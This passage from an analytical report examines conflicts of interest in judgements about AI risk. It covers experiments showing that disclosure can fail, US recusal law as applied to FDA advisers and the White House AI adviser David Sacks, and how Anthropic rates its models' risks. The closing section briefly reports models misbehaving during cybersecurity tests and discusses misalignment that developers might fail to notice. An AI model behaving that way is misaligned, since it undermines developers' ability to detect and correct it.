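Estimates of AI catastrophe meet almost none of these conditions, and there are no outcomes to check them against. Forecasts of AI progress, or of smaller accidents, are a partial substitute because many can be checked within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel could eventually show whether industry staff are more or less accurate than outsiders on such questions. But a bias in those forecasts might not extend to estimates of catastrophe. An executive might exaggerate how fast AI will improve but understate how dangerous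 it will be.

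## Experiments on what disclosure does to advisers and listeners

Stock-market records do not show whether an investor ignored a bank's conflict of interest or never heard of it. In an experiment, researchers can decide who learns of a conflict and then compare the results. In such experiments, disclosure has often made listeners more suspicious, but they have seldom known how far to correct the advice, and some advisers have exaggerated more when listeners knew about the conflict.

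In his doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain argues that disclosure works only under demanding conditions. Listeners must be able to judge how much the conflict has influenced the adviser and then correct for that influence. They must also correct for any harm the disclosure itself causes.

### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure on 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, randomly assigning each to be an adviser or an estimator. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, one per round. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06, with an average of $18.16. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for an anonymous estimator.

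Estimators could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimator knew this. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the guess was too high, up to $5.50 if it was over $5 too high. Estimators in one of these groups knew nothing about this incentive, while those in the other read about it in large bold type just below the advice. Advisers also wrote down a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how much their advice differed from what they believed.

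| Average per round | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
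| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00. Estimators also discounted the advice more. Without disclosure, their average guess was $3.35 below the average advice, and with disclosure it was $6.02 below. The extra discount of $2.67 left $1.33 of the added exaggeration in their guesses. With disclosure, estimators earned about a fifth less and advisers about a quarter more.

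Some of these differences could be due to chance. The increases in exaggeration and in the size of estimators' errors were statistically significant. The rise in estimators' average guess was not (p = 0.19), and the changes in pay were borderline (p = 0.052 for estimators and 0.07 for advisers).

The average guess with disclosure ($18.14) was almost exactly right, but individual guesses can be far off and still average out to the right answer, as when one is $8 too high and another is $8 too low. The students also tended to underestimate the jars' value, so exaggerated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth by accident. To allow for this, Cain recalculated the errors, treating the estimates of advisers with no reason to exaggerate as the jars' true values. The average error was still larger with disclosure ($6.20) than without it ($4.52).

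*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a second experiment, which avoided this problem by using houses near the university, whose prices the participants could judge better. According to the dissertation, 261 people took part, and each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 when the incentive was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. Estimators discounted the advice by about $11,000 when the incentive was secret and significantly more, about $26,000, when it was disclosed. They still earned over a third less per house with disclosure than without it ($0.87 against $1.37).

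### Why advisers exaggerated and listeners corrected too little

The researchers proposed that disclosure affects advisers in two ways. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice further because they expect the listener to discount it.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that follow-up studies supported licensing more clearly than strategic exaggeration, for which the evidence was mixed. Participants judged it less unethical to give deliberately misleading advice if a disclosure came first. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected listeners to dismiss an obvious exaggeration.

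Listeners undercorrect partly because of anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to be pulled towards a number they have just seen. Cain describes a study in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population, which was then 281 million. Some first saw a figure 50% too high, others one 50% too low. The researchers told one group that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer, a second that it came from someone who wanted a low one, a third that it was random, and a fourth that its source might have wanted to influence them. The figures strongly affected the answers, and what students were told about the figures' origin made no significant difference. Knowing the direction of a source's bias may therefore not be enough to correct for it.

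Listeners also need to know how money influences advice. Cain argues that most people think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, when research suggests the bias is more often unintentional. A listener who concludes that an adviser is honest may therefore not correct for the bias.

### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

Disclosure can also make people follow advice that they trust less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report six experiments on this effect in *The Burden of Disclosure*. Loewenstein and colleagues describe one that used two dice with different prizes. Die A was worth more than twice as much on average as die B, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers would get their own die roll only if the person they advised chose B.

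When a conflicted adviser recommended B, 52% of people followed the advice if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. People who received the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but felt more pressure to help the adviser. They were also more uncomfortable about refusing, since refusal could look like an accusation of corruption. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) call this worry "insinuation anxiety" and tested it in four further experiments, including one with money at stake for both the adviser and the person advised.

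The pressure was much weaker when someone other than the adviser secretly disclosed the conflict. It also fell when people could choose in private or had time to think first. These findings suggest that the pressure comes mainly from the relationship with the adviser.

Listeners may even see a financial tie as a reason to trust an adviser. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain warn that patients might take a drug company's payments to their doctor as a sign that the doctor is an expert on its products. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that a blogger's disclosure made readers trust the blogger's expertise more and find the blogger more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

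Other listeners probably overcorrect. In a role-playing study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, participants heard the same recommendation from a doctor with or without a disclosure that he would profit from it. Those who heard the disclosure trusted him less and were less willing to consult him again, though they had no evidence that the treatment was wrong for them. Disclosure is meant to reduce trust somewhat, but a listener who rejects good advice because of a conflict of interest is also worse off.

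### When disclosure helps

The advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not refuse the incentive to mislead. Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that when advisers could avoid a conflict, many did so to have nothing to disclose. Listeners then don't need to know how large the bias is, because the adviser has already given up its cause. Disclosure works best this way for people who can easily refuse the money, such as a professor offered a consulting fee. Cain notes a less welcome response, in which people go out of their way to avoid meeting the technical conditions that require disclosure.

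An unbiased second opinion can also help. In another of the 2011 studies, people took a single piece of conflicted advice nearly at face value, with or without disclosure, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. Loewenstein and colleagues caution that this seemed to work only when listeners knew which adviser had the conflict, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived at the same time.

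Loewenstein and colleagues also cite experiments suggesting that disclosure works better if listeners can punish biased advisers or can learn how to respond through many rounds of feedback. Three rounds of feedback did not help in the coin-jar study. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They argue that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

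Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt many of the encouraging results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has a professional interest in this conclusion because he has spent years documenting how disclosure fails. Still, the distinction between deliberate lies and unconscious bias is useful, because it is easier to spot a lie than to estimate how far bias has shifted an honest opinion.

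In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) reviews the pressure listeners feel to comply and their tendency to take a conflict of interest as a sign of expertise, and argues for policies that resolve conflicts rather than merely reveal them. The coin-jar results don't show that disclosure is usually harmful, as Cain himself writes, and he adds that disclosure probably helps experienced listeners such as institutional investors.

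### Doctors and peer reviewers

Experiments on expert readers are a fairer test of disclosure in science than experiments on students guessing the value of coins, because the students have no training in judging evidence. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) asked 269 US specialists in internal medicine to judge summaries of invented drug trials. Each doctor read three summaries, which varied in the quality of the trial's methods and in its funder. Some summaries named a large drug company as the funder, some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency, and some named no funder.

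The doctors recognised the differences in quality. But The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* reports that they found company-funded trials less credible than other trials of equal quality and were less ready to act on them, whether the trials were rigorous or weak.

The Incidental Economist argues that the doctors' discount could be rational, because a summary can't show whether a company withheld data, left other trials unpublished or used a ghostwriter. Nobody knows exactly how much these problems should lower a reader's trust, so the study can't show whether the discount was too large.

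The doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). This gave them an unusually strong hint about what to look for. Other experiments found weaker effects or none. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised study of general practitioners, reports no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. Disclosure of industry funding had no clear effect on how reliable or relevant they thought the results were. Psychiatrists who received money or visits from drug companies found the trial more credible, so a listener's own ties may also affect judgement.

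*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the most realistic test, run at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 2014 and 2018. The journal normally hides authors' conflict-of-interest declarations from its peer reviewers, but the researchers sent them to about half of the reviewers. The main comparison covered 888 papers with at least one reviewer who saw the declarations and one who did not.

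For papers whose authors declared a conflict, reviewers who saw the declaration gave an average score of 2.96 out of 5, compared with 2.85 from those who did not. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.26, so disclosure is unlikely to have lowered the average score by more than 0.05 points. In an earlier survey, the journal's editors typically said it would take a 0.4-point difference to change their decision on a paper.

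Most of the reviewers who received the declarations remembered seeing them. Reviewers also said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them. But John and colleagues also asked what score they would have given if they had been in the other group. The average answer was 2.67, almost identical to the actual average of 2.69, so the reviewers had hardly made any correction.

This result calls for caution because it comes from one journal, and many of the declared conflicts involved government, university or charity funding, which gives little reason to favour a product. Only 115 papers declared company funding, too few to rule out a small penalty for it. Reviewers could also read the whole paper, so they may have felt able to judge its quality without knowing the funder. John and colleagues reply that if reviewers could already see the bias, papers with conflicts should have scored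 lower even without disclosure, and they did not. But well-funded studies may also be better in other ways, which could have offset a lower score for bias.

John and colleagues also point out that nobody told the reviewers what to do with the information. They could have rejected the paper, checked its methods more closely or asked for another expert. A 2026 AI report that informed its reviewers of conflicts may have had the same problem unless it also told them how to use that information.

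### What carries over to an AI executive's estimate

Most listeners already know that an AI company's chief executive has a stake in the company, so the coin-jar comparison between secret and disclosed incentives doesn't closely match Amodei's case. It is more relevant to undisclosed details, such as the indirect OpenAI stake that Altman did not mention to the Senate in 2023.

Anchoring probably carries over, because it affects people even when they know a number is unreliable. Someone who hears "25%" and decides to ignore it may still give a higher estimate than someone who hears "2%". The expertise effect is also plausible. Listeners may take a founder's shares as a sign of close involvement with the technology and respect his estimate more, although the stake should make them careful.

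The coin-jar estimators who read the disclosure knew that their adviser wanted a high guess, but people disagree about what an AI executive wants listeners to believe. Suppose an executive privately puts the risk at 15% but says 25%. Half the audience suspects marketing and subtracts 10 points, while the other half suspects false reassurance and adds 10. The first half arrives at his private estimate of 15%, and the second half arrives at 35%, which is 20 points too high. The average error is 10 points, the same as if everyone had believed him, but the two halves of the audience are now 20 points apart.

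The evidence on exaggeration applies less well to executives. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers' private estimates differed little between groups, and these differences could be due to chance. Most of the bias was in what they told other people, so the experiment mainly measured deliberate exaggeration. An executive with a large stake may instead come to believe a biased estimate over several years, and a game lasting a few minutes provides little evidence about that. Executives also speak to investors, regulators and potential recruits at the same time, and each group may discount the same statement differently. An executive who expects people to dismiss a warning as marketing might make it stronger or tone it down. In the 2011 follow-up, some advisers strengthened their advice and others toned it down.

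Pressure to comply is unlikely to affect someone watching an interview at home, who can ignore the executive without offending him. It could affect people who deal with him in person, such as a journalist who needs future interviews or an official who negotiates with the company. Letting officials decide later and in private might reduce the pressure, as it did in the dice experiments.

The studies of doctors and peer reviewers are harder to apply to an executive's personal estimate of AI risk, because those readers had research methods to examine and such an estimate has none. Second opinions are easy to find, but they helped in the laboratory under conditions that rarely hold here. Critics dispute whether outside experts are unbiased, an executive's estimate is not clearly biased in either direction, and people seldom hear both opinions at the same time. Listeners also can't learn how much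 to discount an estimate, because they get no feedback.

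## The US recusal law, applied to drug advisers and a White House AI adviser

Recusal, unlike disclosure, does not require anyone to estimate the size of a bias. Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 1962, makes it a crime for federal officials not to recuse themselves from government matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. In recent years the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recused its outside drug advisers more often than it has granted them waivers. The White House applied the same statute to David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and gave him waivers to work on industries in which he still had investments.

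### What section 208 requires

Section 208 covers officers and employees of the executive branch, independent agencies, the Federal Reserve banks and the District of Columbia. It also covers special government employees, who work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. Most outside experts on FDA committees have this status. A company executive who gives a risk estimate on television or to a Senate committee is not a government official, so section 208 does not apply to Amodei's 25% risk estimate.

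An official may not take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that he knows affects a financial interest covered by the law. Giving advice counts as taking part, even if someone else makes the decision. The interest can belong to the official, his spouse, his minor child or a general partner in a business. It can also belong to an organisation where he is a director, trustee or employee, or to a company with which he is negotiating a job. For example, an official whose wife owns shares in a chip maker could not advise on that company's application for an export licence.

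A particular matter can concern one company, as a licence does, or a whole industry, but federal ethics regulations exclude broad policy that affects a large and diverse group of people. According to the Office of Government Ethics, the statute, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, also requires a close causal link between the matter and the official's financial interest. A safety rule for all AI developers would probably meet both conditions for an official with shares in OpenAI. A plan for national economic growth probably would not, and much of AI policy falls between these two examples.

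The official who made the appointment can grant a waiver in advance, after full disclosure of the interest. Under the ordinary test, the interest must be "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. In 1989 Congress added an alternative for special government employees on advisory committees, who can receive a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. A committee member with rare expertise could therefore get a waiver for a shareholding that fails the ordinary test. Agencies must release these waivers on request, though they can withhold some details.

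Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. TRAC, which compiles data on federal prosecutions, recorded two in fiscal 2026. A low count could mean that officials obey the law or that prosecutors seldom enforce it. Recusals and waivers are more informative because they show how agencies apply the law before a violation occurs.

### How the FDA screens its advisers

The FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on questions such as whether to approve a drug. It usually follows their votes but does not have to. Before each meeting, members fill in a form about their investments, grants, consulting work and other interests related to the topic. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, reports that FDA staff rely on these forms and do not check other sources. If staff find a conflict, they either recuse the member or seek a waiver. A separate law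 requires the FDA to publish the type, nature and size of any interest it waives, with its reasons, at least 15 days before the meeting.

Members of 17 drug committees received 2,566 meeting invitations between June 2018 and September 2024, according to GAO. Conflicts led to 123 recusals (4.8%), including cases in which members withdrew by themselves, and the FDA granted 51 waivers (2.0%). The cancer committee accounted for 57 of the recusals and 24 of the waivers. In a separate GAO count, the committees that review opioids had 15 recusals and one waiver in 496 invitations up to May 2025.

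The FDA granted that one waiver to a member who owned shares worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two companies that competed with the maker of the drug under review. It considered this stake insubstantial. The FDA said that the shares were less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate, and that it needed the member's expertise. The waiver covered one meeting in January 2025, and the FDA posted it beforehand.

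The FDA discloses less about what it calls "appearance issues", such as a member's close relationship with someone who has a stake in the outcome. It can authorise a member to take part despite such a relationship, and did so 123 times across all its committees between fiscal 2018 and 2024, but it does not publish these authorisations. In 2019 it also withdrew its ten-step public procedure for judging financial conflicts, and it had not replaced it by March 2026, although a 2012 law requires new guidance. Outsiders can therefore read the FDA's reasons for a particular waiver but not its general method for judging financial conflicts.

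### Whether conflicted members vote differently

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) at the consumer group Public Citizen examined 221 drug advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one committee member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but only 22 of the committee members' appearances, about 1%, ended in recusal.

For 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a specific drug, the researchers calculated what would have happened without the conflicted voters. Excluding them would not have reversed any result, but it would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. Some of this imbalance would appear even without bias, because many of the votes were unanimous. If a committee votes 12–0 for a drug and three members have conflicts, removing them cuts the margin from 12 votes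 to 9.

Comparing members within the same meeting avoids this problem. Members with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely as the others to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). If 60% of members without conflicts voted yes, about 66% of those with conflicts would. Surprisingly, the link was clearest for members with ties to a competitor of the sponsor (the company seeking approval), who were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the sponsor's drug. For ties to the sponsor itself, the estimate was 0.74, but it came from only 11 meetings and had a wide confidence interval (0.39 to 1.39). Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might already have screened out the strongest ties to sponsors, or that people who work with any drug company might be more favourable to the industry as a whole.

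Supporters of the FDA took the unchanged results as proof that its disclosure policy was working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. But at a 2005 meeting outside the study, a committee considered three painkillers of the same type as Merck's rofecoxib, and would have recommended taking two of them off the market if members with conflicts had not voted. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts.

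Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties (p = 0.03). For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). For members who served on advisory boards only for the sponsor, the odds ratio was 4.97. If 60% of members without ties voted for a drug, these ratios would mean that about 69%, 64% and 88% of the three groups, respectively, voted for it.

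Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties bias votes and mixed ties do not. The distinction is plausible, because someone with money from several competitors has less reason to favour one of them, but the evidence for it is not strong. Judging by the published p-values, the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could be due to chance. The advisory board result is much larger, but companies may choose board members who already like their products. Neither study can show how recused members, who may have had the largest stakes, would have voted.

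### Changes to the committees in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 FDA commissioner Martin Makary announced limits, where the law allowed them, on employees of regulated companies serving as official members of the agency's advisory committees. The FDA said these employees could still attend meetings and present their views, and that it could make rare exceptions when nobody else had the necessary expertise.

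The FDA's restriction on industry representatives probably changed few decisions. BioSpace's *FDA Moves To Restrict Industry Influence on Advisory Committees* points out that these representatives already had no vote and could not come from the company whose product was under review. A 1997 law requires some committees to include them. Genevieve Kanter, who published the 2014 voting study as Pham-Kanter, said the harder problem was the scientific members' ties to industry, which the FDA had not yet addressed, according to MedPath's *FDA restricts industry representatives on advisory committees to restore public trust*.

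Makary also promised a greater role for patients and caregivers, whose indirect ties to industry receive less attention. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The FDA treats these ties as appearance issues, which do not require recusal under section 208. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes.

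On 30 September 2026 the FDA began a nationwide search for new committee members. The FDA (2026) says candidates for scientific voting seats must show relevant expertise and an ability to give objective, independent advice. The announcement did not set a new limit on financial ties, but the search could make recusal easier by giving the FDA more candidates to choose from.

### Does strict recusal leave too few experts?

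The main objection to strict recusal is that committees lose expertise. Drug companies hire leading specialists to run trials and advise them, so a committee that excludes everyone with a company tie may lack essential knowledge. Lurie and colleagues mention that no cardiologist attended a meeting on the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

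Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007, tightened the cap each year, and abolished it in 2012. Waivers became less common, but recruiting members was a persistent problem, especially after the rules tightened, according to Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts*. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* reports that vacancy rates reached 24% in fiscal 2012. This is only suggestive evidence that the tighter rules made recruiting harder, because vacancies also depend on the workload and on how quickly the FDA makes appointments. After the cap ended, the FDA still granted waivers to fewer than 4% of participants in every year from 2015 to 2024. It could evidently run its committees with few waivers, though its figures do not show how much expertise the committees lost.

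Peter Lurie, who led the 2006 study, thought the FDA could find qualified experts without ties to drug companies, according to MM+M. He cited the 7 of 16 committees that had kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. But the rates ranged from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee. If specialists in some fields work with companies more often, some committees may be unable to match the lowest rates.

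A committee can also hear from conflicted experts without letting them vote. In Lurie's sample, the FDA recused one member who had invented a competing product, and that member disclosed this and then spoke at the public hearing. The agency also invites guest speakers, who must disclose their interests but do not need a formal waiver. The committee keeps access to most of the expertise and can question the speaker, but a persuasive account of the evidence can still affect other people's votes. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances of a sponsor flying a public speaker to a meeting, which suggests that drug companies think speakers matter.

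Recusal rules also have no effect on committees the agency never consults. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that the FDA asked fewer committees to vote on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021. In 2025 the agency held five meetings of "expert panels", which it regards as outside the law on advisory committees. Strict recusal rules for one kind of adviser may encourage an agency to use another kind.

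### What David Sacks sold and kept

Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the start of Trump's second term. He was a special government employee, so section 208 covered him. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, had invested in both industries.

Before starting the job, Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency investments, including at least $85 million that belonged to Sacks. Weiss (2025) reports in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that the investments included Bitcoin and stakes in the trading companies Coinbase and Robinhood. Craft kept some interests in companies such as BitGo, according to The Daily Hodl (2025), and in funds that owned digital assets, according to NBC New York.

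In a memo of 5 March 2025, the White House counsel, David Warrington, granted Sacks a waiver for these remaining interests. A senators' letter on the Senate Banking Committee website shows that the memo relied on the ordinary test of whether an interest is substantial enough to threaten the integrity of an official's work. Warrington cited the sales as "significant steps to minimize potential conflicts of interest". According to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI Crypto Czar*, the waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This wording allowed Sacks to work on rules for the whole industry but did not cover decisions about a named company.

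Sacks treated his AI investments similarly. A White House memo of June 2025 showed him selling his holdings in companies that build large AI models or run very large data centres, such as xAI and Meta, according to Axios (2025). His former holdings also included Amazon, according to Allyn (2025). But he kept hundreds of investments in other technology companies, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told Allyn that the waivers gave Sacks "basically carte blanche" to influence AI policy in ways that could greatly affect his wealth.

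By making these sales, he gave up possible gains and removed his most direct interest in the success of particular developers. His remaining investments still matter, because a young company that sells AI products can gain as much from light regulation as a large developer can. Spreading investments across many companies also protects against bias less here than it may on a drug committee. Competing drug makers want different results from a vote on one drug, so ties to several of them can partly cancel out. But if a new rule slows all AI companies, an investor in a hundred of them may lose money on nearly every one.

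Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver was also much broader than the one for the FDA committee member in January 2025. It covered a whole industry for as long as he advised on it, while the committee member's waiver covered one meeting and gave a range for the value of the shares. Judging a stake by its share of someone's wealth, as the FDA partly did, would be more lenient for rich officials. Under a 5% limit, a person with $1 million in investments could keep a $50,000 stake, and a person with $500 million could keep a $25 million stake.

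Outsiders could do little to check the White House's judgement. The senators complained that nobody could verify the memo's claims about Sacks's wealth because his financial disclosure form was not public. The Lever noted that Trump had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics a month before the waiver. Neither point shows the waiver was unlawful. The statute leaves the decision to the official responsible for the appointment or someone with delegated authority, even if that person wants the adviser to stay.

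### The *New York Times* investigation

The *New York Times* investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (November 2025) argued that Sacks had helped shape policies that aided his Silicon Valley friends and many of his own technology investments. He had partly drafted the AI Action Plan, which Trump presented in July 2025 at a forum where Sacks had brought together officials and technology executives. Sacks disputed the article, and his spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest and said his government service had cost him money.

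The investigation shows that the policies could benefit Sacks, but not that he chose them for that reason. A venture capitalist who has spent years backing technology companies may sincerely believe that light regulation is best for the country. Sacks has himself questioned others' motives, accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation. Section 208 is useful in such disputes because it applies based on an official's financial interest in the matter, so nobody has to establish a motive. A waiver removes that protection.

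Critics also questioned how long Sacks could keep his special status. Senator Warren's office argued in a 2025 letter that special government employees have looser ethics rules because they work no more than 130 days a year. Private companies can even pay them for time they spend working for the government. Sacks left the post in March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton, a Trump loyalist*. The council is an advisory committee, so if Sacks serves on it as a special government employee, the White House could grant him a waiver under the alternative test by certifying that its need for him outweighs the conflict.

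### Jay Clayton and advisers outside government

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. Clayton had already rejected a pause in development and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

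Clayton is a lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, with no background in the technology industry. His clearest known financial link to AI is Apollo Global Management, an investment firm whose board he once chaired, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Apollo has put billions of dollars into financing AI and digital infrastructure, according to Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*. Reports of his appointment don't describe his current holdings, so it is unclear whether he still owns Apollo shares.

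The former post would not by itself require recusal, because section 208 concerns an official's current interests and negotiations for future jobs. Owning Apollo shares could require it if a decision directly affected their value. A federal programme to finance data centres would be more likely to have such an effect than a general report on AI risk. Senate-confirmed officials like Clayton normally sign an ethics agreement before they take office. In one published by the Office of Government Ethics, a nominee for US chief technology officer promised to avoid any particular matter that would "directly and predictably" affect his financial interests, unless he had a waiver or exemption. Any agreement Clayton signed as intelligence director might need new commitments now that he also works on AI policy.

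Sacks was still advising Trump on AI in October 2026, and so was Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Section 208 would cover Huang's advice only if he gave it as a government officer or employee, including a special government employee. If he advised the president informally as a chief executive, the statute did not require him to disclose his Nvidia shares, sell them or recuse himself.

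## Staff, evaluators and auditors who judge a developer's models

Section 208 does not cover the people who decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release, because they work for private companies. Their findings matter more in practice than any executive's personal estimate of AI risk, since the company acts on them at once. Developers still make most of these findings themselves, and many of their employees own company shares. Outside evaluators check part of the work but depend on the developer for access, and as late as October 2026 Anthropic had the right to veto one of their reviews.

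### How Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card, the report on a model's tests and risks that developers publish at launch. In the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low". It also concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own development work that it could attribute to AI.

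The summary of these findings doesn't give a probability for "low", so one reader may take it to mean 1% and another 0.01%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the company's models together, explains the rating through a series of claims, many with a probability expressed in words. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company has failed to notice. If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

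Small biases can compound in this kind of argument. Suppose the true chance of hidden misalignment is 2% and the chance that safeguards would then fail is 40%, so the risk is 2% × 40% = 0.8%. If optimism lowers each estimate by a quarter, to 1.5% and 30%, neither would look unreasonable to a reviewer, but the calculated risk would fall to 0.45%, a little over half the true figure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5 describes how staff reach their findings. They test several versions of a model during training, then consider the trend across those versions when judging the one they intend to release. They use automated tests, experiments on how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, and assessments by outside experts. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests on Opus 5.

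In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi describes how Anthropic reviewed a model released in February 2026. One team evaluated its capabilities, another criticised that team's work, and the result went to an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Amodei then made the decision. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy the same month. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version lets senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust veto large advances in capability. The Trust elects some of the directors, and Anthropic described its members as financially disinterested when it announced the Trust in 2023. The trustees are the clearest example of structural independence in this process, but they are far removed from the testing.

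Neither the summary of the Opus 5.5 findings nor the July description of the process mentions whether the people involved own shares. A bank analyst who rated Anthropic's shares would have to disclose owning any, under the FINRA rule that followed the stock research scandal. Most readers of a system card probably assume that staff have shares, so a general statement would tell them little. They would learn more from knowing how many of the people who made and reviewed a finding had shares, and roughly how much of their wealth was in them.

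Anthropic has sometimes published risk findings that were inconvenient for it. In July it rated the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 "very low", but by the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 it had raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The August report also revealed that filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. Anthropic found the fault itself, and outsiders would probably never have heard of it otherwise.

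These admissions were embarrassing, but a finding of "low" still allowed Anthropic to release its models. A finding that delayed a launch would be a harder test of its staff's independence. Amodei has cited the delay of an earlier model, Mythos, as an example, and thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* agrees that this and other safety decisions on Amodei's list were costly.

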